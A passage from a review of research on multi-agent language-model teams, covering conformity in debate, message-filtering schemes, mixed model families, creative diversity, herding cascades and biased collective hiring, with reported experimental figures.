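Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity and report that up to 85.5% of agents in their main experiments adopted their colleagues' most common answer. That figure appears to include agents that already held the answer or would have reached it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues separated these cases from real influence in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026).

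Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. In one run the agent saw nothing from the others, in another it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. This produced 5,200 cases, each pairing one agent with one question.

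When agents reconsidered their answers without seeing anything from other agents, they changed them in 37.0% of cases. This rose to 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. To isolate the effect of other agents, Hao et al. looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only when it also saw the reasoning, which introduced 166 errors and corrected 146.

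Even 29.3% may overstate how much agents influence each other. GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt vary, so an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try without seeing any messages. On the same benchmark, the rate of change without messages was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

On the disputed questions, agents that read their colleagues' reasoning were right 45.9% of the time, against 42.2% for agents that reconsidered alone. But the team's majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, because reading the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Reading the reasoning also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

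A further test suggests that agents are swayed mostly by how many others give an answer, as in the urn model. Hao et al. showed an agent four colleagues' answers and varied how many were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the debates themselves, some agents had a wrong answer that they also kept when working alone. About half of these had no colleague with the right answer, so following others could not help them.

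Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent conformity, and found that predicting which agents were easily influenced helped little without some sign of which were right. They first gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of agents predicted to be most likely to adopt a colleague's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

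### Choosing whom to hear

One way to limit messages is to learn a fixed network in advance. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this using the team's score on 40 training questions. Each permitted link between two agents has a weight, initially 0.5, which is the probability that a trial network includes it. A program samples 10 or 20 networks, runs the team with each, and adjusts the weights to favour links from the networks that score well. It then removes from each round of discussion the agents whose links have the lowest total weight. Next, it resets the weights, retrains them with a preference for simpler networks, and deletes the weakest links. The main experiments remove 10% or 20% at each stage, and the team uses the trimmed network for every new question.

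With Llama 3 8B, AgentDropout's trimming raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 65.7% to 68.7%. When agents were removed at random but links were still chosen by training, accuracy was 66.7%. Wang and colleagues include no baseline with an equal token budget. The closest is a vote over five independent samples from one model, which scored 67.4% with 22% of AgentDropout's tokens, so an equal budget would have allowed more than 20 samples. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, AgentDropout led the five-sample vote by only 0.9 points. All three models date from 2024.

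A fixed network's main weakness is that it cannot adapt to each question. Because the agents have different roles, training can identify which roles tend to be useful, but an agent removed from the network cannot contribute even when it alone has the right answer.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, make a new choice in every round. Their system, DEAR, uses the similarity between agents' responses as its signal. Each agent adds a short conclusion to its reasoning, and a text encoder turns both into lists of numbers. DEAR compares these and gives each pair of agents a similarity score between 0 and 1. For an agent in a team of V, whose scores add up to E, it then calculates

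weight of a colleague = similarity to that colleague / (E + V)

uncertainty = V / (E + V)

In a team of three, an agent whose similarity scores are 0.9 and 0.5 gives its colleagues weights of 0.20 and 0.11 and has an uncertainty of 0.68. A small network uses these values from the whole team to select which agents will read which colleagues' responses in the next round. A second network sets how random each agent's next answer will be. Training rewards both networks when the team's final answer is right and doesn't change the language models.

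With Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, DEAR gave these averages over four maths and four question-answering benchmarks:

| | Maths | Tokens per problem | Question answering | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

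No baseline uses exactly as many tokens as DEAR, but one form of voting uses more and the other uses fewer, and both score at least five points lower. This is better evidence than there is for AgentDropout, although the token counts leave out training. DEAR also beat three other debate methods when run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are closer to current models, but that comparison did not include voting.

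DEAR's weakness is that similarity measures agreement, and a wrong majority can agree as closely as a right one. Only training can make DEAR favor correct answers. Because each agent has a fixed persona and the first network can distinguish the agents, it may learn which personas are more reliable.

Passing on only the messages that agents mark as confident can favour confident errors, Wu and colleagues argue, because models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Data from Bertalanič and Fortuna support this. Before debate on GSM-Hard, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. Ministral's average confidence was 99.6 when it was right and 95.0 when it was wrong. After debate, its agents reported 98.1 on average but were right only 14.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to perplexity, which measures how predictable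 a text is to the model that wrote it, because fluent reasoning can still be wrong.

In their own comparison, however, CortexDebate, which relies on confidence, scored lower than ordinary debate on maths (63.5% against 65.3%) but higher on question answering (67.2% against 65.5%). A score that did track correctness would provide the bias towards right answers that debate needs according to the martingale result.

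### Passing on evidence without the answers

In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) filter what messages contain. They tested this on tasks in which agents hold different facts, which is not the usual setting for debate. In their example, several agents diagnose a patient who has chest pain. All have read a chart that suggests a heart attack, and three each have one further test result, which together point to a tear in the aorta. In an ordinary exchange, most messages repeat the chart and the diagnosis of a heart attack, drowning out the test results.

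The signal is whether a message contains evidence that its reader lacks. A program called a router looks for messages that restate a sentence from the sender's own evidence, which it recognises by the sentence's rarer words. It forwards the original sentence, at most once per round, to each agent that does not have it. It leaves out the sender's reasoning and answer:

inbox = evidence sentences that other agents have restated − sentences the reader already holds

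The name comes from the way inhibition in the brain can suppress an input that many cells share while letting a rare one through.

In groups of 4 to 32 agents running Qwen3-8B or Olmo-3-7B, the router raised average accuracy by 39 to 77 points over ordinary messages, depending on the model and benchmark. It also used 10% to 46% fewer tokens, so extra tokens cannot explain the gain. On one benchmark, accuracy also rose by 63 points with GPT-6 Luna and 59 with Claude Haiku 5.5, which are much closer to the current frontier than the models in the debate experiments.

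The router scored 68 to 86 points above a random selection of the same size, so shorter inboxes were not enough by themselves. Leaving out the senders' reasoning and answers also mattered. When Siboni and colleagues put them back beside the same evidence, accuracy in groups of 16 fell from 88% to 44% with Qwen3-8B and from 88% to 54% with Olmo. Like the receivers Gong and colleagues studied, these agents had the evidence but were still misled by the conclusions that came with it.

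The router does not check whether evidence is true, and a false sentence that the researchers planted lowered accuracy. The router also needs a list of each agent's original evidence, so it would block useful partial results that appear in no source, such as a piece of working code. In an ordinary debate, every agent has read only the same question, so no agent has a sentence that the others lack. The router would then deliver nothing, and the agents would be back to correcting their own answers in isolation.

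## Complete solutions exchanged between different model families

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so mixing model families should make a team more diverse. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) studied how reading each other's complete solutions affects that extra diversity.

The teams used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025 that are generations behind those in use in December 2026. The 11 tasks were optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every solution. Agents saw one version of the score while they worked, and a hidden, often stricter version graded each team's final solution. On the scale used here, 0 is a trivial solution and 1 is the best known result.

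The three families did well on different tasks. When each model made eight attempts and kept the best, Claude scored 1.000 on circle packing and GPT-4o 0.519. On the Erdős task, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, GPT-4o scored 0.710 and Claude 0.131. Gemini led with 0.610 on difference bases, a puzzle about sets of whole numbers. A team with all three can therefore find good solutions that a team of copies of one model would miss.

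Four of the ten workflows used a single agent, which made one attempt, kept the best of eight, revised its own work or ran an evolutionary search guided by the scores. The other six used several agents, and two of them were chains, one of copies and one of mixed families:

- **Chain:** each agent revises the previous agent's solution.
- **MAgICoRe:** a solver writes a solution, a reviewer criticises it and a refiner revises it, for two rounds.
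- **Debate:** two agents propose solutions and criticise each other's for two rounds, then a synthesiser merges them.
- **Planner:** one agent splits up the task, others work on the parts and an integrator assembles the results.
- **Mixture-of-Agents:** three agents propose solutions without seeing each other's, and a synthesiser combines them.

All ten had the same limits, including 200,000 tokens and ten minutes per run.

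### What the messages added

Ann and colleagues measure the effect of messages against an independent baseline:

interaction gain = score of the interacting team − score of the same agents working in parallel without messages

These are the averages over eight tasks:

| Workflow | Copies of one model | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| MAgICoRe | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
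| Planner | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In Chain, MAgICoRe and Debate, exchanging messages helped teams made up of copies of one model but hurt teams that mixed different models. This loss is the "interaction tax" in the paper's title. Mixture-of-Agents, whose proposers never read each other's work, avoided it.

Mixed teams and teams of copies have different baselines, so a mixed team can have a negative interaction gain and still finish with solutions nearly as good as those from a team of copies. On the Erdős task, the published scores imply that the mixed team's baseline was 0.43 higher. The chain of copies gained 0.43 and the mixed chain lost 0.08, so the mixed chain finished only 0.08 behind, although its gain was 0.51 lower. The mixed team would still have done better without messages, but most of the difference in gain comes from its higher baseline.

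The Erdős task also strongly affects the averages. Without it, MAgICoRe's gain is almost zero for both kinds of team, and Chain's changes only from −0.003 to −0.014 between them. Only Debate's gain still differs widely, from −0.007 to −0.109, mostly because of the difference bases task. Each average comes from five runs per task, and every workflow scored zero on two of the eight tasks.

No multi-agent workflow beat the best single-agent workflow on average, though Mixture-of-Agents came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The comparison favors the single-agent workflows, because the researchers picked the best one for each task after seeing the results.

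### Do agents copy the solutions they read?

Ann and colleagues argue that an agent that reads a complete solution edits it instead of trying another approach, so solutions converge within one round. They support this mainly with a fall in the average distance between solutions, from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after. But their appendix shows that both numbers come from mixed Mixture-of-Agents teams, the first without the synthesiser and the second with it, so the fall does not measure the effect of agents exchanging solutions with each other. In debate, the average distance was 0.312, about the same as for independent attempts.

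The distance between a team's successive solutions is better evidence. In debates on difference bases between different model families, this distance was 0.956 between the first and second rounds, when agents had exchanged only critiques. It fell to 0.479 between the second and third rounds, after agents had read each other's full solutions. In teams of copies of the same model, it fell only from 0.950 to 0.891. The mixed team's raw score, where lower is better, improved from 889 to 72 after the critiques, then worsened to 274 after the full solutions were shared.

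Every workflow submits the solution with the best visible score it has found, so a bad final round does not necessarily ruin the result. But the team loses attempts it could have used on a different approach.

An agent can also get stuck near an existing solution without a teammate. With Gemini alone, the best of eight fresh attempts at the 100-city route averaged 50,786 in length. Repeatedly revising one solution gave 53,239, and adding a reviewer that was also Gemini gave 53,351, so most of the loss appeared without any message from another agent. On a task about polynomials, revising one solution was again worse than making fresh attempts, and adding a reviewer made the results slightly worse.

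The synthesiser in Mixture-of-Agents rarely combined proposals. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best one at least 80% of the time. It improved on the best proposal in 60% of circle-packing runs but made it worse in half of the difference-bases runs. A separate experiment on three tasks found almost no difference between synthesis and simply choosing the highest-scoring proposal.

In that experiment, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than teams of copies, but without the Erdős task the advantage was 0.014, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every Erdős run examined, and that function happened to score well. Mixed teams averaged 0.568 on this task when they chose the best proposal, whereas GPT-4o alone scored 0.710. The mixed teams' advantage on this task came from including GPT-4o, and a team of GPT-4o copies would have had it too.

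### Faults that are easy or hard to find

On two of the tasks, a solution that breaks a rule is worthless. Knapsack asks for the most valuable selection from 50 items that stays under a weight limit. 3AP-Free asks for as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, such as 4, 7 and 10. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, that produced a valid solution:

| | Copies of one model | Mixed families |
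|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, Debate | 2 | 10 |
| Knapsack, MAgICoRe | 1 | 2 |
| 3AP-Free, Debate | 6 | 0 |
| 3AP-Free, MAgICoRe | 6 | 3 |

Mixing model families made debate much better at one task and much worse at the other. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, but the differences for MAgICoRe could be.

Ann and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easy the fault is to locate. A reviewer can find an overweight knapsack by adding up the weights, and can then name an item to remove. The message is short, the reader can check it, and acting on it leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. In 3AP-Free, the reviewer has to find an evenly spaced triple in the solution, and there are 2,450 possible triples between 1 and 100. Repairs can also cause new faults. The set (1, 2, 4, 5, 10) contains no evenly spaced triple, but adding 7 creates both (1, 4, 7) and (4, 7, 10). A reviewer that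 cannot find the fault can only offer general advice, which may lead the reader to change parts that were right.

This account of when critique should help is sensible, but another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with it. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, the number of valid ones rose from 0 to 7 out of 15 on Knapsack and from 0 to 11 out of 15 on 3AP-Free, so critique helped more on the task where faults are supposed to be harder to find. That difficulty therefore can't be the only reason mixed debates failed on 3AP-Free. Which model did the reviewing may also matter, but two tasks are too few to tell.

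Critique was less reliable on two tasks where almost any solution earns some score. The first round of critique made solutions worse in 17 of 30 runs (57%) on those tasks, compared with none of 30 on the rule-based tasks, Knapsack and 3AP-Free. Part of the difference arises because nearly all first attempts at the rule-based tasks were invalid, so their scores could not fall. An earlier abstract of *The Interaction Tax* attributes the 57% to different agents reading each other's work, but all of those runs used only Gemini.

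Ann and colleagues suggest that agents could send scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure instead of complete solutions. They did not test which works best. On difference bases, results improved after agents exchanged critiques, which is encouraging, but the critiques always came before the full solutions, when there was more left to improve.

### Mixing models when no program can score the answers

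*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixture-of-Agents. The original design arranges agents in layers, and each agent after the first layer reads all the complete answers from the layer before. The version in *The Interaction Tax* has only one layer of proposers, so its success provides little evidence about the original design.

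Wang and colleagues tested their system on 805 everyday instructions, with GPT-4 judging each answer against its own. When Qwen1.5-110B combined answers from six different models, all from 2024 or earlier, the results won 61.3% of comparisons, against 56.7% when it combined six of its own answers. Writing a combined answer also beat picking one, unlike in the optimisation tasks. This is probably because a good explanation from one answer fits with a good example from another, whereas joining halves of two routes rarely makes a short one.

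But using another model, WizardLM, for all the proposals worked better than mixing, with a win rate of 63.8%. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) also found, on many benchmarks, that combining several answers from one strong model often beat combining answers from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality.

A mixed team's performance also depends on how well it can recognise its best answer. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), diversity helps a team if its answer selector is better than a certain threshold and hurts if it is worse. Optimisation tasks suit mixed teams because a program that scores every solution is an unusually good selector. Teams that must decide by discussion do worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), agents tended to compromise instead of deferring to their expert, and teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than that expert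 even when told who it was.

### Ideas and stories

Brainstorming and creative writing have no single best answer, and someone who runs a team several times usually wants different results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, measured this variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains. A set of five stories scores between 1, if they are identical, and 5, if they have nothing in common.

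In one experiment, the five agents in each team ran different small models, the newest from 2025. The agents proposed research ideas or solved practical puzzles with household objects, either independently or with two rounds of debate. A judge model then picked one response from each team, and a larger model scored that response's quality out of 100.

| | Ideas: quality | Ideas: diversity | Puzzles: quality | Puzzles: diversity |
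|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Creative-MAD | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

Debate again reduced diversity, but only by 4% and 9%, and quality rose by more than five points. Teams of copies showed the same trade-off. With Qwen3-8B, increasing debate from one round to five raised the quality of research ideas from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered their diversity from 2.54 to 2.38. So the interaction tax on quality does not apply to this kind of work, at least when a language model judges quality.

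In Creative-MAD, the researchers' own form of selective communication, each agent keeps one style of thinking throughout, such as analytical or emotional, and reads only the two responses least like its own. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the diversity of research ideas from 2.47 in ordinary debate to 3.04. When agents read two random responses instead, diversity was 2.88, so most of the gain came from the fixed styles or from reading fewer messages, and the rest came from choosing the least similar responses. Quality hardly changed. People who compared Creative-MAD with ordinary debate on 40 prompts found its outputs more varied on 35 and had no overall preference on quality.

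However, some of the added variety is useless. One Creative-MAD team, asked how to carry a lamp too big for a backpack, reflected on the relationship between object and container but never proposed a way to carry the lamp. Such an answer still raises the Vendi Score because it is different.

Outputs can differ between runs even when agents converge within each run, because five teams could each agree on a different story. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that differences between runs require agents to stay diverse within each run. In their own tests, however, agents with different professional personas converged about as fast as identical agents, yet their research ideas varied as much between runs as those of teams that did not debate (both scored 2.58).

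Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied who speaks to whom in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of agents, mostly running DeepSeek-V3 from 2024, discussed 20 research topics and wrote one proposal per session. Over all topics, proposals from groups of equals with the personas of first-year PhD students had a Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88). In groups with a leader, the other agents mostly developed the directions the leader assigned, and fewer than 1% of sessions had a turn that opened with disagreement.

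Mixing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 raised the diversity of the expert groups by 34%. It made no clear difference to the student groups on the five topics in that test, but it also raised their diversity in a larger test on all 20 topics. Mixing model families therefore seems to add variety even though the agents read each other's contributions, so their ideas do not seem to converge completely.

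Chen and colleagues report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. This fall comes entirely from dividing by seven instead of three. Each group wrote one proposal per session regardless of its size, and the diversity score for 50 proposals rose from 3.09 to 3.32.

They also recommend that agents write down their own ideas before reading anyone else's. In their controlled test, however, groups of senior-researcher agents that did this produced less varied proposals than groups that could see everything from the start (2.67 against 3.13), and this held for all 20 topics. Writing first made almost no difference for student groups. The agents later discussed their ideas and merged them into one proposal, so starting independently did not preserve variety in the final proposals. In *The Interaction Tax*, by contrast, the Mixture-of-Agents proposers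 never discuss anything.

Ideas may narrow even without messages from other agents. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much closer to current ones. The agents kept using new words, but what they talked about stayed close to where it began. None of 13 remedies, including mixing model families, reliably restored diversity. One form of training made runs differ, but only because the agents repeated different nonsense in each run.

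A single model that kept reading its own output also levelled off in this way. Kong and colleagues suggest that this may happen because of how models generate text: each new passage builds on earlier ones and reinforces whatever already dominates. This fits the finding that Gemini did worse when it revised its own solutions than when it started afresh. But a conversation with no goal is unlike most work, so the result does not show that agents with a task and new information would narrow as much.

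Using different model families may also help less in creative work than in optimisation. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, independently trained models often produce similar responses to creative prompts.

### Talking together and acting separately

Agents that control separate resources don't have to settle on one solution. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) simulated drones, each controlled by a language-model agent, responding to up to three disasters on a 10-by-10 grid. The disasters could move, grow or appear without warning. After a discussion, either the team voted on a single destination for all the drones, or each agent chose its own.

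Teams whose agents chose separately reached 95.2% of active disasters, against 67.9% for teams that voted. This comparison is unfair to voting, because voting sends every drone to the same cell even when there are disasters elsewhere. Drones that moved at random also did better than voting, reaching 75.4%. Comparing only teams whose agents chose separately is more informative. Those that did not talk first reached 84.3%, so discussion added about 11 points. When agents talked but all had the same role, they reached 89.2%, which suggests that part of the benefit came from giving them different priorities, such as saving lives or protecting roads.

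Wu and Ito also found that moderate disagreement worked best. Coverage was below 80% when all drones went to the same place, highest when they were an average of about 2 to 3.5 cells from the most popular destination, and lower again when they spread out further. But this distance measures where the drones went, and agents that agree completely about the situation might still send drones to different fires.

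Another of their simulations is a fairer test of forced agreement, because a single agreed contribution could succeed. Agents had to contribute enough money to fund a public good while the amount required kept changing. Teams that agreed on one contribution funded the good 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for teams whose agents decided separately after discussion. In the disaster simulation, separate decisions also did better with all eight model combinations tested. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and o3-mini, all of which are generations behind current models.

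## Networks of agents that settle on an early wrong claim

In a large team, a mistake can reach agents that never read the original message, because agents that did read it repeat the mistake to others. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict when this leads to a wrong consensus, using only measurements of how a single agent responds to messages.

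Each team of 32 agents judged whether one claim about the climate was true. The agents all ran Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small 2024 models from the debate experiments. Fukushima set how many agents started with the correct answer. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote a two-sentence message defending its current answer, read the messages it received, and then had to answer again with a single letter, without reasoning first.

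A program decided who read whom. For each agent, it went through the other 31 in random order and accepted some of them as sources. It always accepted the first, and after that

chance of accepting the next source = e^(−α × sources already accepted)

If α is 0.2, an agent with five sources has a 37% chance of gaining the next candidate as a sixth, and agents end up reading about ten others. If α is 1, the chance is under 1%, and agents end up reading about four others. Fukushima calls α the "message capacity", a confusing name because agents read fewer messages when α is higher.

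### Predicting a tipping point

Before running any teams, Fukushima put 31,824 separate queries to the model, randomly varying the messages it read. Its answers approximately followed this rule:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting lean + a × correct messages − b × wrong messages

Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of a correct answer, and positive log-odds mean a correct answer is more likely than not. The starting lean describes how the model answers before it reads any messages, and it differs from claim to claim. The weights a and b shrink as the number of messages grows. With eight messages, a is 0.31 and b is 0.51, so a wrong message has more influence than a correct one.

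The rule shows how a team should develop from round to round. Suppose each agent reads eight messages, half of them correct. With a starting lean of 0.94, the average for the 17 claims in the queries, the log-odds of a correct answer are 0.94 + 4 × 0.31 − 4 × 0.51 = 0.14, or a 53% chance. Slightly more than half the agents will be right in the next round, so agents will then read more correct messages, and the share of correct agents will tend to grow. With a starting lean of 0.16, the chance is 35% and the share will shrink. Some teams have a tipping point, a share of correct agents above which the team moves towards a correct consensus and below which it moves towards a wrong one.

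A wrong consensus should be harder to sustain when agents read fewer messages. With a lean of 0.94, an agent answers correctly about 4% of the time after reading eight wrong messages, and about 36% of the time after reading only one. If agents read little, a team that is almost entirely wrong therefore keeps producing correct answers, and those answers can spread. Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read fewer than 6.4 others on average.

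### A correct majority that usually lost

The prediction failed. When 24 of the 32 agents started on the correct side, that side won only 28% to 45% of runs, depending on α, where a win meant that at least 60% of agents were correct after eight rounds. When eight or fewer started on the correct side, 98% of runs ended in a wrong consensus with α at 0.2, compared with 75% with α at 1. Reading fewer messages thus seemed to help, but much less than Fukushima had expected, since the original calculation gave 0.1% with α at 1. Even the fall to 75% is uncertain, because the runs covered only four claims and the 95% confidence interval extends from 44% to 100%.

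The four claims, all false, were that the polar bear population has been growing, that sea level rise is decelerating, that solar and wind facilities take more energy to build than they ever produce, and that ocean acidification is often harmless or even beneficial. Fukushima had picked claims on which the model was close to undecided. The model's starting leans on them were between 0.16 and 0.55, far below the average of 0.94 used in the prediction.

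This difference explains most of the failure. With these lower leans, an agent that reads six correct messages and two wrong ones has a 73% to 80% chance of being right, about the same as the 75% of agents that were right at the start. Even a three-to-one majority could therefore barely sustain itself. When Fukushima repeated the calculation with each claim's own lean, the predicted share of correct agents was typically within about nine percentage points of the actual share. That calculation was done after the teams had run, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

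Correct agents gave way easily even when prompts reminded them of their own previous answers. The prompts in these runs had no such reminder, but in separate runs that included one, at least 97% of teams with few correct agents at the start still reached a wrong consensus.

### Agreeing with the sentence

Wrong messages had more influence because Llama 3.1 8B tended to affirm whatever claim it was judging, even when it was false. Fukushima tested this by negating the four claims. For example, "Sea level rise is decelerating" became "Sea level rise is not decelerating", which changed the correct answer from false to true. Teams mostly affirmed both versions, so they finished with 98% to 100% of their agents correct on the negated claims, compared with 0% to 43% on the originals.

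Teams also moved to the correct side on three true claims, even when only four of the 32 agents started there, so the model is not simply biased towards false statements. However, the rewrites were imperfect opposites. One was not a strict negation, and a model classified the paired sentences as contradictory in only 70% to 85% of checks.

In the urn model of debate, right and wrong answers carry equal weight, so messages are neutral on average. Fukushima's teams show how the wording of a question can bias the messages. Limiting how much agents read does not correct this bias, because it removes correct and wrong messages alike. Asking the question in both wordings would at least reveal the bias.

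The forecasts worked better for Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025 that did not share this tendency to affirm. Fukushima calculated that a team needed about 20% of its agents to start out correct to reach the right answer on the polar bear claim, and about 70% on a true claim about the history of sea levels. Both figures were close to what happened. On eight further claims, the calculation predicted the right kind of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions, and its tipping points were off by an average of 0.04. A developer may therefore be able to find out which questions a team will get wrong by testing one agent on the same questions.

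Fukushima also tested single agents running Llama 3.3 70B, but not teams of them, and detected no difference in influence between messages that affirmed a claim and messages that denied it. All three models are generations behind those in use in December 2026, and agents that reason before they answer may respond to messages differently.

### Popularity among songs

When a group's choice has no right answer, the concern is that it may not reflect what the members prefer. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, agents rewarded for picking the same word as a partner can all settle on a word that each would disfavour if it chose alone. Larger groups settled more predictably, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

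In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this with 48 computer-generated songs. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all the song titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents took turns and exchanged no messages, so they could learn about each other's choices only from the number of recommendations each song had received.

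The researchers ran 17 "worlds" for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, and the researchers used each song's share of these agents' recommendations to measure its intrinsic appeal. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents saw the counts next to the titles, which were listed in random order. In eight worlds with strong influence, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list. The human comparison came from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment with the same structure in which people listened to 48 unfamiliar songs and could download them.

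Hashemi and colleagues then compared how well a song's intrinsic appeal and the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world predicted its popularity. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the first 30 agents' choices cover only the recommendations of later agents.

| | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
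|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Under weak influence, the first 30 agents were a better predictor than appeal for 12 of the 13 models, all except GPT-5. Under strong influence, they were the better predictor for all 13. For people, this was true only under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, where the correlation under strong influence was 0.998 for the first 30 agents and 0.118 for appeal.

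A high correlation with the first 30 agents could occur without herding, because all the agents in a world run on the same model, and early and late ones may choose the same songs because they have similar tastes. Comparing worlds gives stronger evidence. Two groups of 720 agents that saw no counts ranked the songs almost identically, but when agents saw the counts, the same song could do well in one world and badly in another.

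The five reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano), which work through a problem before answering, were less easily swayed. Under strong influence, the other eight models moved 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did, and their results varied nearly twice as much from world to world. Three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also herded less, but most of the high scorers were reasoning models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. All 13 models are at least a generation behind the current ones, so current models may herd less on a task like this.

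Once a world had drifted from its agents' own tastes, reasoning did not reliably bring it back. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the songs' appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models under strong influence, the average change between halves was close to zero. The comparison is rough, because the agents read lyrics and recommended songs, while people heard the music and downloaded songs.

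An early lead lasts partly because agents can recommend only songs they have read, so a good song that few agents select gets few chances to catch up. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased, though the differences between models remained.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that more capable models are worse at correcting early judgments, in a task that has right answers. Four agents with different roles assessed simulated credit applications in turn. Agents running small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, whereas those running models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. The large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024 and neither a reasoning model, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the results with songs.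 Changing the order of the four roles shifted the large models' approval rates by at least 14 percentage points, so whoever spoke first influenced the decisions, and the agreement was not entirely due to agents reaching the same decision independently.

### Hiring that is faster and more biased

Hiring has a right answer when one group of candidates is better than the rest, but not when all groups are equally good. Gao and Bai (2025) tested both situations in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*. A later preprint of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds an experiment on hiring professionals. The figures here are from the 2025 manuscript.

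In every round, ten managers each hired a candidate from one of ten groups and saw whether the hire succeeded. In one condition, each manager learned only from its own hires, and in the other, all ten saw every choice and result. The managers were either simple programs that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability (1,000 rounds), agents running GPT-4o (200 rounds), or people (50 rounds).

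Gao and Bai measured how evenly the managers spread their hires using entropy, which is highest when every group receives a tenth of them.

| | One best group: extra successes from sharing | Equal groups: fall in entropy from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o agents | 4.75% | 58% |
| People | 17% | 49% |

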